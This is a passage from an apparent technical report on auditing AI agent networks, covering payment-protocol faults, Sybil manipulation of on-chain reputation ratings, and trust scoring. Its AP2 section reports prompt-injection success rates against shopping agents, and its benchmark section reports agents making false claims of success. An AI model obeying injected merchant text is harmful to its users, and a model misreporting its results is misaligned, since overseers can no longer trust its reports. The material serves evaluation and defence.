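| One payment, many deliveries | 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live test service | 248 deliveries, one payment | *Five Attacks* |
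| One payment, two deliveries | 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests through an official facilitator | Occurred in 6% of rounds | Ling and colleagues |
| Payment used for a different item | 100 rounds with two items at the same price | Worked in all 100 | Ling and colleagues |
| Delivery without payment | 50 simultaneous requests to an AI service, on one small allowance | 50 deliveries, 4 payments | Ling and colleagues |
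| Payment without delivery | Attacker submits a customer's signed payment before the facilitator does | Customer charged, service refused | *Five Attacks* |

The 248 deliveries come from the most successful round, not an average one. The 6% rate comes from three rounds out of 50, which is consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 16%. The test of payment without delivery showed that the attack works but did not measure how often it succeeds. In the test with the small allowance, 8% of requests led to a payment, but these payments covered only about 2% of the value delivered. A report should therefore give losses by value as well as by count.

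Some of these faults have simple remedies. When the researchers' own server recorded each payment's identifier before delivering, repeated requests no longer produced extra deliveries. Waiting for more blocks to be added to the blockchain also protects against payments that are later reversed, but it increased the delay from 1.6 to 25.1 seconds. Without waiting, up to 5.2% of deliveries in the simulation ended up unpaid. That figure largely reflects the 5% chance of reversal the researchers had chosen, so it isn't an estimate for a real blockchain.

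An auditor who looks only at the blockchain will miss many of these faults. When a server delivers twice for one payment, the blockchain shows one valid payment, just as it would after an honest sale. Ling and colleagues found no duplicate payments in the public settlement records, and a failure rate of only about 0.02%. They also found that one official software package delivered files without collecting payment if the server used a redirect, a common way to serve large files. Neither the blockchain nor the facilitator records these deliveries, so the auditor has to match the server's delivery log to the payments.

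The reverse error is also possible. A facilitator can time out and report a failed payment while the transaction is still pending. If the transaction then succeeds, the merchant has the money but its accounts don't show the payment. A purchasing agent that responds to the failure message by signing a new payment will pay twice.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for such mismatches in mathematical models of x402, AP2 and two other protocols. A typical rule requires every effect to have an earlier event that justifies it:

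$$\text{effect at time } i \;\Rightarrow\; \text{matching requirement at some time } j < i$$

For a service paid in advance, every delivery must follow a settled payment for the same item. The analysis covered 86 cases, of which 46 reproduced known problems or checked the method and 40 were new findings. They show that a protocol permits a harmful sequence of steps, but not that the sequence is common. The researchers confirmed ten representative findings with software or executable traces. In an audit, a program can apply the same rules to a network's logs and list every delivery that has no matching payment.

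### Valid payments for the wrong purchase

A payment can satisfy every such rule and still be for something the user didn't want. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) observed this weakness in early tests of AP2, whose mandates protect the payment but not the reasoning that led to it.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, measured three attacks in which a merchant adds text to a product description. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run on by default, plus the model's later release for the third attack:

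| Effect on the shopping agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Looks up another user's payment methods | 90% |
| Builds an order that differs from what the user was shown | 56% |
| Switches to a more expensive product because of a claim about stock or the product line | 73.3% |

The first attack happens before there is an order, so no mandate covers it. The other two can produce orders with valid signatures. The third worked on all 17 Google models tested, but succeeded only 1.2% of the time against one of the two models from other companies.

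The tested sample agent set no limits on price or merchant, although AP2 supports them. A deployment that uses these limits might lose less money. AP2's designers expect attackers to manipulate agents, and they rely on such limits to contain the damage. An auditor should therefore check that the mandates contain limits, especially since an empty list passes AP2's check without a warning.

Louck and colleagues also built a defence that ties each payment lookup to the user's session and each line of the order to the displayed listing. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks and no legitimate purchases. It can't detect the third from the order, because the order matches the listing, so it asks the user to confirm spending that the original request didn't authorise. Switching products would be sensible if the merchant's claim were true, so an investigator would need a copy of the claim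 and evidence of what was in stock.

The AP2 attacks are better evidence of what is possible than of how often such attacks happen. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to the newer version of AP2 and rate eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on a testbed they built because no complete public deployment existed.

### Acceptance and disputes

Even a fairly accurate acceptance check can produce many unfounded disputes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are bad, and the check rejects 90% of bad translations and 5% of good ones. It will reject 90 bad translations and 45 good ones, so a third of the rejections are mistakes. It will also accept the other 10 bad ones.

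If all the rejected translators file a dispute and an arbitrator decides 90% of cases correctly, nine bad translators will win and four or five good ones will lose. Buyers will then have paid for 19 bad translations, counting the ten that passed the check. A report that gave only the arbitrator's 90% accuracy would leave out both kinds of loss. Reports should also state how long disputes take, since an honest translator may be waiting for the money.

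Some faults appear only after the deadline for disputing them. The company might not discover that the notice period is wrong until it tries to end the contract, months after that deadline. Testers should therefore include errors that appear at different times and report how much of the loss occurs after the deadline.

### AgentValve

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting losses in advance, without an arbitrator. The system is meant for open markets, where Sybil identities can give each other good reviews. Agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another, and a buyer can pay a seller only if a path of trust between them has enough free capacity. If the buyer trusts an intermediary with €10 and the intermediary trusts the seller with €5, the buyer can pay at most €5 along that path.

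A program on the blockchain transfers the money at once and reserves the same amount of trust on every link of the path. The buyer's feedback determines what happens next:

- Positive feedback frees the reserved trust and adds direct trust from the buyer to the seller, equal to the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or no feedback before the deadline, only frees the reserved trust.
- Negative feedback permanently removes the reserved trust.

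All payments from honest agents to attackers have to cross a link between the two groups. If $C_t$ is the total capacity of these links at time $t$, the amount that honest agents have at risk, $F_t$, satisfies

$$F_t \le C_t$$

If honest agents trust a group of attackers with €20 in total, they have at most €20 at risk at that moment, however many identities the group uses. In simulations, this limit held with up to 10,000 false identities. Two simpler policies, which allowed larger payments to sellers with more positive feedback, put 10,000 times as much at risk. The researchers kept the total amount that honest agents trusted attackers with fixed, so the result follows from the design. It shows that the rule works, but not how much honest agents would trust attackers with in a real market.

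The protection also blocks legitimate payments. In a trust network derived from Ethereum transactions, AgentValve could carry only 50% of randomly chosen payments, even at the most generous setting reported. The network lacked capacity for 44%, and limits on the route blocked the other 6%. At the same setting, AgentValve could carry all the payments in the largest simulated network, which was denser. A payment over a single link cost about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, which is reasonable for a €500 translation but not for a one-cent request.

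AgentValve leaves much of settlement unsolved. The money moves before the buyer judges the work, and negative feedback doesn't bring it back. The limit also applies at any one moment and doesn't cap total losses. If buyers don't notice bad work before the feedback deadline, the trust becomes available again and the seller can repeat the fraud. Ten undetected frauds of €20 would cost €200. If the buyers gave positive feedback by mistake, the attackers' limit would grow.

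Unfounded complaints can do damage too, because negative feedback removes trust along the whole path. In a worst case with paths of 16 links, an attacker could destroy €15 of trust between honest agents for every €1 it had paid them. In the network derived from Ethereum, the average peaked at €3.60 per €1. An attacker can also block honest buyers without filing a complaint, by reserving trust, waiting for the deadline and reserving it again. A test of AgentValve should therefore include malicious buyers as well as malicious sellers.

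### The cost of an audit and what it reveals

The audit test should record how long each investigation takes. Suppose an investigator needs 40 minutes at €60 an hour, or €40 per case. Auditing a random 5% of jobs then adds €2 to the average cost of a job, which may be acceptable for €500 translations. If a translator cheats on 20 jobs and an audit always detects it, the chance of catching at least one is

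$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Very small payments are not worth auditing individually by hand. Ling and colleagues found a median price of $0.01 among x402 services that charge a fixed price for varying amounts of computing. One €40 investigation would cost as much as thousands of payments at that price. Software can match payments to deliveries, and people can then examine clusters of mismatches rather than individual sales.

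More complete records also expose more confidential information. The translation job's records include a confidential contract, the price and the names of subcontractors. A report should list who can read each item and how long they keep it. The tester can also repeat the audit test with names, prices or contract text removed. If investigators find the responsible agent in 80% of cases with full records and 78% without the contract text, there is little reason to give them the contract.

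Technical measures can reduce exposure. AP2's mandates use a format that lets the holder reveal some fields and withhold others. Publishing a hash instead of the record also helps, but a plain hash doesn't hide information that is easy to guess. If a record contains only a price of up to €500, there are about 50,000 possible amounts, and a laptop can hash all of them in under a second to find the match. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing prevents this, as long as the value stays secret.

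Public blockchains reveal information even when the content of a job stays private. Anyone can reconstruct AgentValve's trust network from public data, including which agents trust one another and by how much. A competitor could use this data to identify a translation firm's regular customers, and the firm cannot delete those records.

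## Single trust scores: how they are computed, used and manipulated

After a job, a marketplace updates the translation agent's reputation, often as a single number that the next buyer sees. Zhu and colleagues recommend a profile with several dimensions instead, but a single number has practical advantages that a profile would have to match.

### The case for one number

A purchasing agent choosing among 40 translation agents, each with five separate results, will usually find that none is best on all five, so it has to weigh one result against another. Steinle (2025), in *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, tested how far a buyer can narrow the choice without weighing results. Removing every language model that another model beat on all characteristics left seven of eight models in one evaluation. In another, it left between 11 and all 21 models, depending on how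 Steinle combined the detailed results.

One number also fits an automated rule. *Skillsets on the Chain* (2026), a proposed system for controlling which agents may use a network, updates an agent's trust score *T* after each check of its skills:

$$T_{\text{new}} = \rho\, T_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\, s$$

Here *s* is the result of the latest check and *ρ* is the weight given to the agent's history. If the trust score *T* falls below a threshold, a program on the blockchain can block the agent or take its deposit. How quickly this happens depends on *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, an agent with a trust score of 0.95 can score zero on four checks in a row and keep its access until a fifth zero takes it below the threshold.

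People benefit from a single number too. A manager can see that a supplier's score has fallen from 90 to 75 in a month without comparing ten separate results, and a small company may not know how to interpret a revocation delay or an over-exposure rate.

### What a weighted sum assumes

The usual way to combine *c* component scores is a weighted sum:

$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{c} w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{c} w_i = 1$$

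Under this formula, strength in one component offsets weakness in another at a fixed rate. If security has a weight of 8% and following instructions 15%, a 16-point gain in following instructions makes up for a 30-point loss in security. Such a trade may be sensible between speed and price, but a translation agent that leaks contracts doesn't become safer by following instructions better.

Xiong and colleagues found a real example in ERC-8004, the blockchain registries described earlier. They ranked registered agents by how complete their registration was and by how actively their owners maintained it, then averaged the two ranks. Agents on BNB Smart Chain had the highest median, 0.62, compared with 0.43 on Base and 0.32 on Ethereum. Yet they also had the lowest average maintenance score of the three, 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thousands of complete but identical registration files had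 offset the lack of activity.

### AgentAudit and its cap

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, address this problem with a weighted sum that has an upper limit after a severe failure. Their software, developed in an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, examines a record of everything an agent did during a task. It gives ten scores from 0 to 100:

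| Component | What it checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | The agent worked from the user's original request | 15% |
| Tool correctness | The tools returned correct results | 15% |
| Planner | The plan was logical and efficient | 10% |
| Tool selection | The agent chose suitable tools | 10% |
| Tool invocation | The agent gave the tools the right inputs | 10% |
| Alignment | The agent's safety reasoning was sound | 10% |
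| Memory | The agent retrieved the right memories | 8% |
| Tool faithfulness | The answer matched what the tools returned | 8% |
| Security | The agent resisted attacks | 8% |
| Execution integrity | The agent took the expected steps | 6% |

If security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity is 29.9 or lower, the composite score can't exceed 30. For example, if all ten components had equal weights, an agent with 95 in nine components and 25 in security would average 88, but the cap would reduce its score to 30.

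Because of the cap, a small change in a score near the limit can change the composite sharply. In the same example, a security score of 30 gives a composite of 88.5, while 29.9 gives 30. The tool faithfulness score can trigger the same drop, and it depends partly on a language model's judgement, which may vary by more than a tenth of a point.

The cap also misses some severe failures. An agent with zero for instruction integrity and 100 for everything else would score 85, although in practice an attack that replaced the user's instructions would probably lower the security score too. The security score is a weighted average over six types of attack. If an agent always obeys instructions hidden in emails but resists the other five types perfectly, its security score is 85 and its composite falls by only 1.2 points. An agent could fail completely against four of the six types and still have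 a security score of at least 30, just above the limit.

### What AgentAudit's experiments found

Nag and colleagues ran five models on nine tasks, some of which contained an attack:

| Model | Mean composite | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1 | 90 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 80.6 | 30 | 99 |
| Sarvam 105B | 57.6 | 19 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.7 | 13 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.6 | 13 | 47 |

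GPT-5 scored 90 or more on seven tasks and exactly 30, the cap, on the other two, so its mean does not represent its score on any task. Sarvam and Llama had low means for different reasons. AgentAudit, which also classifies behaviour, most often classified Sarvam as carrying out malicious instructions and Llama as failing to understand the task. A company might reduce the harm from the first problem by restricting the agent's permissions, but it would need a more capable model to fix the second.

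Some of the scores conflict with these classifications. On the email task, which contained hidden instructions, Claude scored 91 even though AgentAudit classified it as carrying out the attack. GPT-5 scored 30 on the same task, but AgentAudit classified it as safe because the model had failed to understand what to do. The main cause recorded for that failure was execution integrity, which also covers delays and unnecessary steps, so the 30 doesn't necessarily indicate a security breach. The classifications aren't fully reliable either. On a trip-planning task with no attack, AgentAudit classified both Claude and GPT-5 as complying with a malicious instruction.

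The ranking of the models is also weak evidence because each model attempted each task only once, and the judge for all the runs was Claude Sonnet 5, which came first. Nag and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say that the weights still need calibration. AgentAudit evaluates single agents, not networks, so a high score for the translation agent wouldn't show whether it passes on too much authority or accepts a false answer from a subcontractor. The evaluation also requires a full record of the run, which a translation firm may not want to share with its customers.

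### How the weights decide the winner

Two people can agree on every component score and still disagree about which agent is most trustworthy. Steinle shows this with results for eight language models on eight characteristics, including privacy, fairness, toxicity and three kinds of robustness. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any weighted score. The table includes two additional calculations from the same data, for 18% and for exactly equal weights:

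| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (12.5% each) | 69.2 | 72.5 | **74.7** |
| 18% for each kind of robustness, 9.2% for the rest | 71.2 | **72.0** | 71.0 |
| 20% for each kind of robustness, 8% for the rest | **71.9** | 71.8 | 69.7 |
| 30% for toxicity, 10% for the rest | 63.6 | 67.4 | **75.8** |

Raising the weight of each kind of robustness in turn from 12.5% to 20% produces three different winners. None of these weights is obviously unreasonable, so a developer who sets the weights after seeing the results can often choose the winner. Anyone who publishes a composite score should fix the weights before seeing the results and state how far the weights could change before another agent took the lead.

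Steinle defends a single score but objects to plain averages because they ignore what the user values. Steinle instead proposes preference sampling, which draws thousands of random sets of weights for criteria such as privacy and finds the winning model under each set. A model's score is the share of draws it wins. A user who cares about privacy can make high privacy weights more likely, and can tilt the draws further if confident in that preference. In an evaluation of 21 models, GPT-4 won 45% of draws when no criterion was favoured. With a slight tilt towards privacy, Llama 2 led with 44%, and with a strong tilt it won 99%.

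This score has a clearer meaning than an average, and it shows how much the ranking depends on the weights. But a good all-rounder can score poorly. The model ERNIE had the second-highest average of the 21 but won almost none of the neutral draws, because some other model was nearly always slightly better. Steinle notes that the score is also relative. An agent's score can fall when a strong competitor joins the registry, although the agent hasn't changed. Even if all the candidates are unsafe, one may still win most of the draws.

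### What a reputation score would need

Composite scores such as AgentAudit's combine test results, while reputation scores combine ratings from clients. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for using the ratings in ERC-8004 as a trust score:

- The ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few dishonest reviewers can't move the score as far as they like.
- Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
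- Manipulating the score costs more than the manipulator can gain.

They conclude that the registry, as deployed by May 2026, met none of these conditions. The registry doesn't store an official score. Each rating has a number and up to two tags indicating what the number measures, and a built-in function averages the ratings for the reviewers and tags the user selects.

The numbers are often impossible to compare. Under various tags, reviewers recorded scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 values were above 100, nearly all of them revenue figures. Selecting a single tag doesn't solve the problem. Among 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum, the median was 4 but a quarter were 86 or higher, so some reviewers were apparently rating out of 5 and others out of 100. If two satisfied clients rate the translation agent, one giving it 5 out of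 5 and the other 95 out of 100, the mean is 50.

There is also little evidence that reviewers had used the agents they rated:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A client may have good reasons not to publish proof of payment, so Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had. The others could have paid in another way, but most ratings have no public sign of a purchase.

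Reputation has limits even when no one manipulates it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that relying on reputation often favours established agents, and that reputation is slow to reflect harms that are hard to trace, such as a leak of private data.

### How many false ratings it takes

The built-in function returns a plain mean, and the registry accepts values up to 10³⁸, so one false rating can produce any score. If the translation agent has 20 ratings with a mean of 80, a single rating of 290 would raise the mean to 90. Having many ratings does not prevent this. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its score to zero.

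Limiting ratings to a maximum prevents this but still allows an attacker to submit many false ratings at the maximum. Let *n* be the number of existing ratings, *m* their mean, *t* the target and *v* the maximum. After *k* ratings at the maximum, the mean reaches the target if

$$\frac{nm + kv}{n + k} \ge t$$

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with *k* gives *k*(*v* − *t*) ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*), so the attacker needs

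$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(t-m)}{v-t} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 20 ratings averaging 80, a target of 90 and a maximum of 100, *k* is 20. At the median cost per rating, this attack would cost about $1.10 on Ethereum and 5 cents on Base. Raising the target to 95 increases *k* to 60, which is still cheap.

Most agents have far fewer than 20 ratings. The average per rated agent is 2.0 on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues applied the formula to tags that appear to use a 0–100 scale. On each blockchain, the median agent needed one extra rating of 100 to reach a mean of 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer.

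To compare this cost with the potential gain, the researchers used payments on Base that they could attribute to a single agent. The median agent with such payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. An agent's past income isn't an attacker's profit, so the exact ratio means little. But compared with the price of a €500 translation, even the price of a rating on Ethereum is negligible.

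### Means and medians

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest values. To push a median to any value they like, attackers need to control about half the ratings. A smaller change can be much easier, however. These examples assume 20 honest ratings and a scale from 0 to 100:

| Honest ratings | Attacker's aim | False ratings needed with a mean | False ratings needed with a median |
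|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | Raise the score to 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Ten at 60, ten at 100 | Raise the score to 90 | 20 | 1 |
| All 95 | Lower the score below 90 | 2 | 20 |

The median protects much better against a competitor who wants to ruin a good agent's score. It doesn't help in the first example, and it is worse when honest clients disagree, because a single extra rating can then move the median from 80, halfway between the two groups, to 100. Neither method works well if an agent has three ratings and an attacker can add ten for a few cents. The registry also lets one account rate the same agent repeatedly, and on Base one reviewer did so up to 1,181 times. Counting only one rating per account would stop this, but an attacker could open more accounts.

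### Who wrote the ratings

To estimate how many reviewers belong to coordinated groups, Xiong and colleagues traced where each account's first money came from. A new blockchain account usually needs some of the blockchain's currency to pay fees. If account A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, the method places B and C in one group. It also links groups across the three blockchains when they share an address. Xiong and colleagues call the reviewers in these groups Sybil-flagged, meaning that one party may control many of them:

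| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sybil-flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from these reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of money doesn't prove shared control. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account, and a platform may give new users a small starting balance. The study excludes smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as funders, but not exchanges that use ordinary accounts. Xiong and colleagues report no false-positive rate, so the percentages are best read as the share of reviewers with a suspicious funding history.

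Their data contain another sign that the method may flag real customers. On Base, it flags 92.6% of the ratings submitted with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. The researchers conclude that such claims are worth little because nobody verifies them. However, 668 of these ratings refer to real payments into one shared escrow account, which holds money until a job is done. Attackers may have paid their own agents, or a platform may have funded the accounts of genuine clients.

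The method also misses some groups. One operator on Base used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one then made no further transactions. This pattern is hard to explain as independent reviews, but the funding link doesn't count towards the flagged percentages because the money came through a smart contract.

The behaviour of some flagged groups is stronger evidence than their funding. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, for only 312 agents. These ratings were almost certainly automated, but their purpose is less clear because 73% of the scores were 70. Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings lowered the median agent's score by about 9 points on BNB Smart Chain and barely changed it on Base.

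Ethereum shows clearer signs of promotion. Flagged ratings there had raised the median agent's score by 11 points. Among agents with a valid registration file and a declared service, the ones buyers are most likely to consider, the increase was about 16 points. The study doesn't show whether any buyer lost money as a result.

### The specification's defences

ERC-8004 leaves most of the work of judging ratings to its users. Its built-in summary function requires them to name the reviewers to include, and the specification warns that an unfiltered summary is open to Sybil attacks. Naming reviewers works if the company already knows reliable ones, such as five firms it does business with. But those firms may never have rated the translation agent, and there is no established system for finding other trustworthy reviewers. Users can also select a tag, but the problems of mixed scales described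 above still apply.

The specification expects outside services to calculate more sophisticated scores. For example, Quicknode (2026), a blockchain services company, gives less weight to ratings from accounts with little history. This makes a quick attack harder, but it also discounts ratings from honest new clients, and a patient attacker can prepare accounts months in advance. Outside services work from the same ratings, so they can discard suspicious ones but can't recover honest ratings that nobody submitted.

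The registry prevents an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating the agent, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. The August 2025 draft by De Rossi and colleagues was stricter because an agent had to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. That would have stopped strangers from posting bad ratings, but an attacker could still have accepted fake tasks from its own accounts.

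Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, verified evidence of a payment or task, and a limit on the total influence of accounts with the same funder. Requiring verified payments would add little more than fees to the cost of an attack, because an attacker who pays its own agent gets the money back. A limit for each funder would work better against cheap accounts, but it could also treat all the customers of one exchange as a single reviewer.

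Better ratings still wouldn't determine how much a buyer should pay based on a score. *AgentValve*, by Zhang and colleagues, points out that reputation scores don't limit a buyer's losses. A purchasing agent with the rule "hire anyone above 90" would risk €5 or €50,000 on the same score, so the company using it needs a separate spending limit.

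## Trust profiles: what to report and how to decide from them

A company can't tell from a score of 90 whether a network of agents will leak its contracts, because networks with very different weaknesses can have the same score.

### Two networks with the same average

Suppose the company is choosing between two networks of translation agents. A tester attacks each network in five ways, one for each dimension of trust that Zhu and colleagues distinguish, and runs each attack 200 times. A run passes if the attack causes no failure in the dimension it targets. The networks and their results are invented.

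| Dimension | What should hold under attack | Network A passes | Network B passes | 95% interval for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Agents are who they claim to be and can do what they claim | 180 (90%) | 198 (99%) | 96% to 99.7% |
| Authority | Agents act within the company's permission and intent | 180 (90%) | 110 (55%) | 48% to 62% |
| Information | Messages and sources are traceable, unaltered and current | 180 (90%) | 196 (98%) | 95% to 99% |
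| Collaboration | Group decisions stay sound when some agents err or cheat | 180 (90%) | 198 (99%) | 96% to 99.7% |
| Settlement | Payments, records and responsibility come out right | 180 (90%) | 198 (99%) | 96% to 99.7% |

Each network passes 900 of its 1,000 runs, so both average 90%. But suppose the company sets a gate of 80%, a minimum that every dimension must reach. Network A passes because its interval in each dimension is about 85% to 93%. Network B fails on authority, where the upper end of its interval is only 62%.

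The networks have the same average only because it weights every attack as equally likely and every failure as equally costly. If an authority failure costs €5,000, because it exposes a confidential contract, and any other failure costs €100, the average loss per attacked run is €108 for A and €451 for B. Assuming that attacks are equally likely is also unsafe, because an attacker who knows B's weakness will target its authority checks and succeed 45% of the time, whereas no attack on A succeeds more than 10% of the time.

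### The argument for a profile

Zhu and colleagues argue that each dimension can fail while the others hold. A forged identity is a failure even if the agent never exceeds its permissions, and a manipulated majority can reach the wrong decision even if every message is authentic. They conclude that no single metric is enough, so testers should report a profile that shows which dimensions are vulnerable, how failures spread between them, and which controls would help.

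The first step of this argument is convincing, but it shows only that a network like B is possible. If the five dimensions usually rose and fell together, a single number would lose little information. There is some reason to expect this, since Zhu and colleagues also argue that failures spread, for example when a fraudulent participant gets too much authority. The survey has no data on how far the dimensions vary separately. The argument also gives no reason to withhold an average from readers who can see all five results.

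The closest data come from the four checks, mentioned earlier, that Sediqin and colleagues applied to recorded benchmark passes. They re-ran the benchmark's own grader, traced where the agent's answer came from, compared the agent's claim of success with what had happened, and repeated the task five times to see whether the result was stable. These are the numbers of recorded passes that cleared each check:

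| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Grader confirmed the pass | 50 | 156 |
| Answer was traceable | 53 | 161 |
| No serious false claim | 77 | 168 |
| Result was stable | 64 | 112 |
| Cleared all four | 19 (23%) | 76 (42%) |

Averaging the four checks would give 73% on the first benchmark and 83% on the second, far above the share of passes that cleared all four. If the checks failed independently, about 22 and 81 passes would have cleared all four, close to the actual 19 and 76, so the checks contributed largely separate information. The agents also failed for different reasons. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12 of its 18 passes to the check on where answers came from. Claude Opus 5 lost 8 of its 20 to re-grading and only 3 to the answer-source check.

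These checks covered single agents and don't correspond to the five dimensions. They show that separate results can reveal much more than an average, but not that this holds for agent networks. A tester could find out by running all five attacks on several dozen networks and measuring how strongly the five pass rates correlate.

### What a complete profile contains

Each dimension needs more than a percentage. The authority entry for network B, again invented, might look like this:

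| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 110 of 200 attacked runs passed (55%), and 196 of 200 clean runs (98%) |
| 95% interval | 48% to 62% attacked, 95% to 99% clean |
| Attack conditions | Requests beyond the permission: 99 of 100 runs passed. Instructions hidden in the contract: 11 of 100 passed |
| Attacker | Controls one subcontractor and the text of the contract |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tools and protocol of each agent, and the grader |
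| Date | 7 to 11 September 2026, void after any change of model or permission rules |
| Source | Independent tester, using the operators' own agents in a sandbox |
| Untested | Revocation during a payment, and chains of more than three agents |
| Effect on other dimensions | 60 of the 90 failures also led to a wrong payment |

The attack conditions show why a single figure for authority can mislead. Network B almost always stops requests that exceed a permission but rarely resists hidden instructions, and its combined figure of 55% describes neither result. A profile with just five numbers still has this problem, because each dimension is itself an aggregate. The remedy is to divide a dimension wherever its parts call for different action. Here the company needs protection against hidden instructions, and tightening the permission checks would achieve almost nothing. Two kinds of hidden instruction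 don't need separate figures if they would lead to the same decision and the same repair.

Dividing results makes each one less certain because it rests on fewer runs. If network A passed 80 of 100 runs with hidden instructions and all 100 of the other runs, its interval for hidden instructions would be 71% to 87%. The company could no longer be confident that A meets a gate of 80% on the attack that matters most.

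The last row shows that attacks on Network B's authority led to a wrong payment in 60 of 200 runs (30%). Its 99% for settlement comes only from attacks on settlement, so a buyer who read only that result would expect wrong payments in about 1% of runs. A complete profile therefore includes a grid with the five attacks as rows and the five kinds of failure as columns. The diagonal contains the headline results, and the other 20 cells show how often each attack causes other kinds of failure.

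Some effects only appear in the next task. Zhu and colleagues point out that a disputed settlement can corrupt the reputation records used to decide later admissions. To measure this, the tester should carry the records from the first round of tasks into a second and count how often the purchasing agent hires the attacker again.

Version numbers matter because a new model can change some results more than others. On Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues found that 10.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's passes cleared all four checks, compared with 37.8% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The direction of a change can also depend on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 had more stable results than Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, but on Agents' Last Exam its results varied on 38% of tasks, compared with 22% for Opus 5. The intervals overlap, so these differences may be due to chance, but they are a good reason not to assume that a result holds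 for a new version or a different kind of work.

### Untested parts and selective reporting

The more results a developer has, the more freedom it has to choose favourable ones. Suppose a network has a true pass rate of 80% against each of 20 attacks, and the developer tests each attack 50 times. By chance alone, the best five results will average about 87%. Leaving out a whole dimension can have a larger effect. Network B's average rises from 90% to almost 99% when the authority dimension is left out.

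Publishing a fixed list of dimensions and attacks before the test makes omissions visible. Every item on the list should appear in the profile, marked "untested" where there is no result. A single score doesn't prevent omissions, since the developer can just as easily choose what goes into it.

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) has a useful rule for reporting gaps in a trust profile. AGTP is a proposed protocol for AI agents, and the specification is an individual draft that no standards body has adopted. In an agent's identity document, which can list several dimensions of trust, a value of "null" means that the issuer of the score uses that dimension but has no result for this agent. A missing entry means that the issuer doesn't assess that dimension. A buyer could treat null as a reason to ask for a test and a missing entry as a reason to look for another issuer.

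Missing results also affect any gate. Sediqin and colleagues counted a pass as a failure if they could not re-run its grader, as happened with 10 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam. Leaving those ten out raises the share that cleared all four checks from 22.6% to 25.7%. Their rule is safer for a buyer, because otherwise an operator could avoid a gate by making its network impossible to test. The report should still separate failed tests from missing ones, since an honest operator can fix a missing test by giving the tester access.

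### What existing formats report

Hood's draft requires a single score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the neutral value for agents without much history. Scores for five dimensions are optional: provenance (how well the agent has proved its identity), attestation (evidence about how its software runs), behavioural history, reputation among other agents, and compliance. The buyer decides from the single score unless it explicitly applies its own weights. The issuer chooses the formula for the single score. In the draft's example, that score is 0.78, although the four available dimensions average 0.825. Hood recommends that issuers publish their method, but doesn't require it.

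This is only the outline of a profile. Each dimension must be a single number between 0 and 1, so a result from ten interactions looks the same as one from 10,000. Behavioural history also combines permission violations with time in service, so an old agent with many violations could get the same value as a new one with few. An issuer can add its own dimensions, so it could publish authority separately, along with the lower end of the authority interval.

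Hood's draft sets stricter rules about dates than most published scores follow. Every score must state when it was calculated, and the draft recommends that buyers reject scores older than 24 hours for simple queries, one minute for delegating elevated authority, and 30 seconds for purchases. But it also allows issuers to refresh the scores of agents that make purchases only every five minutes. At that rate, a score would be fresh enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. More importantly, a recent calculation can rest on old evidence, as when an issuer recalculates a score every 20 seconds from a test done in March.

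The Trust Index (March 2026), a companion to the Agent Name Service, scores agents on five dimensions and has four profiles for different kinds of use. Courtney and colleagues divide its evidence into three layers: registration records, which prove who controls a domain; audits and compliance reports from outside organisations, which might be updated yearly or quarterly; and records of transactions and disputes, which can change within seconds. These sources differ so much in age that a single date for the whole evaluation would be misleading, so each dimension needs its own date.

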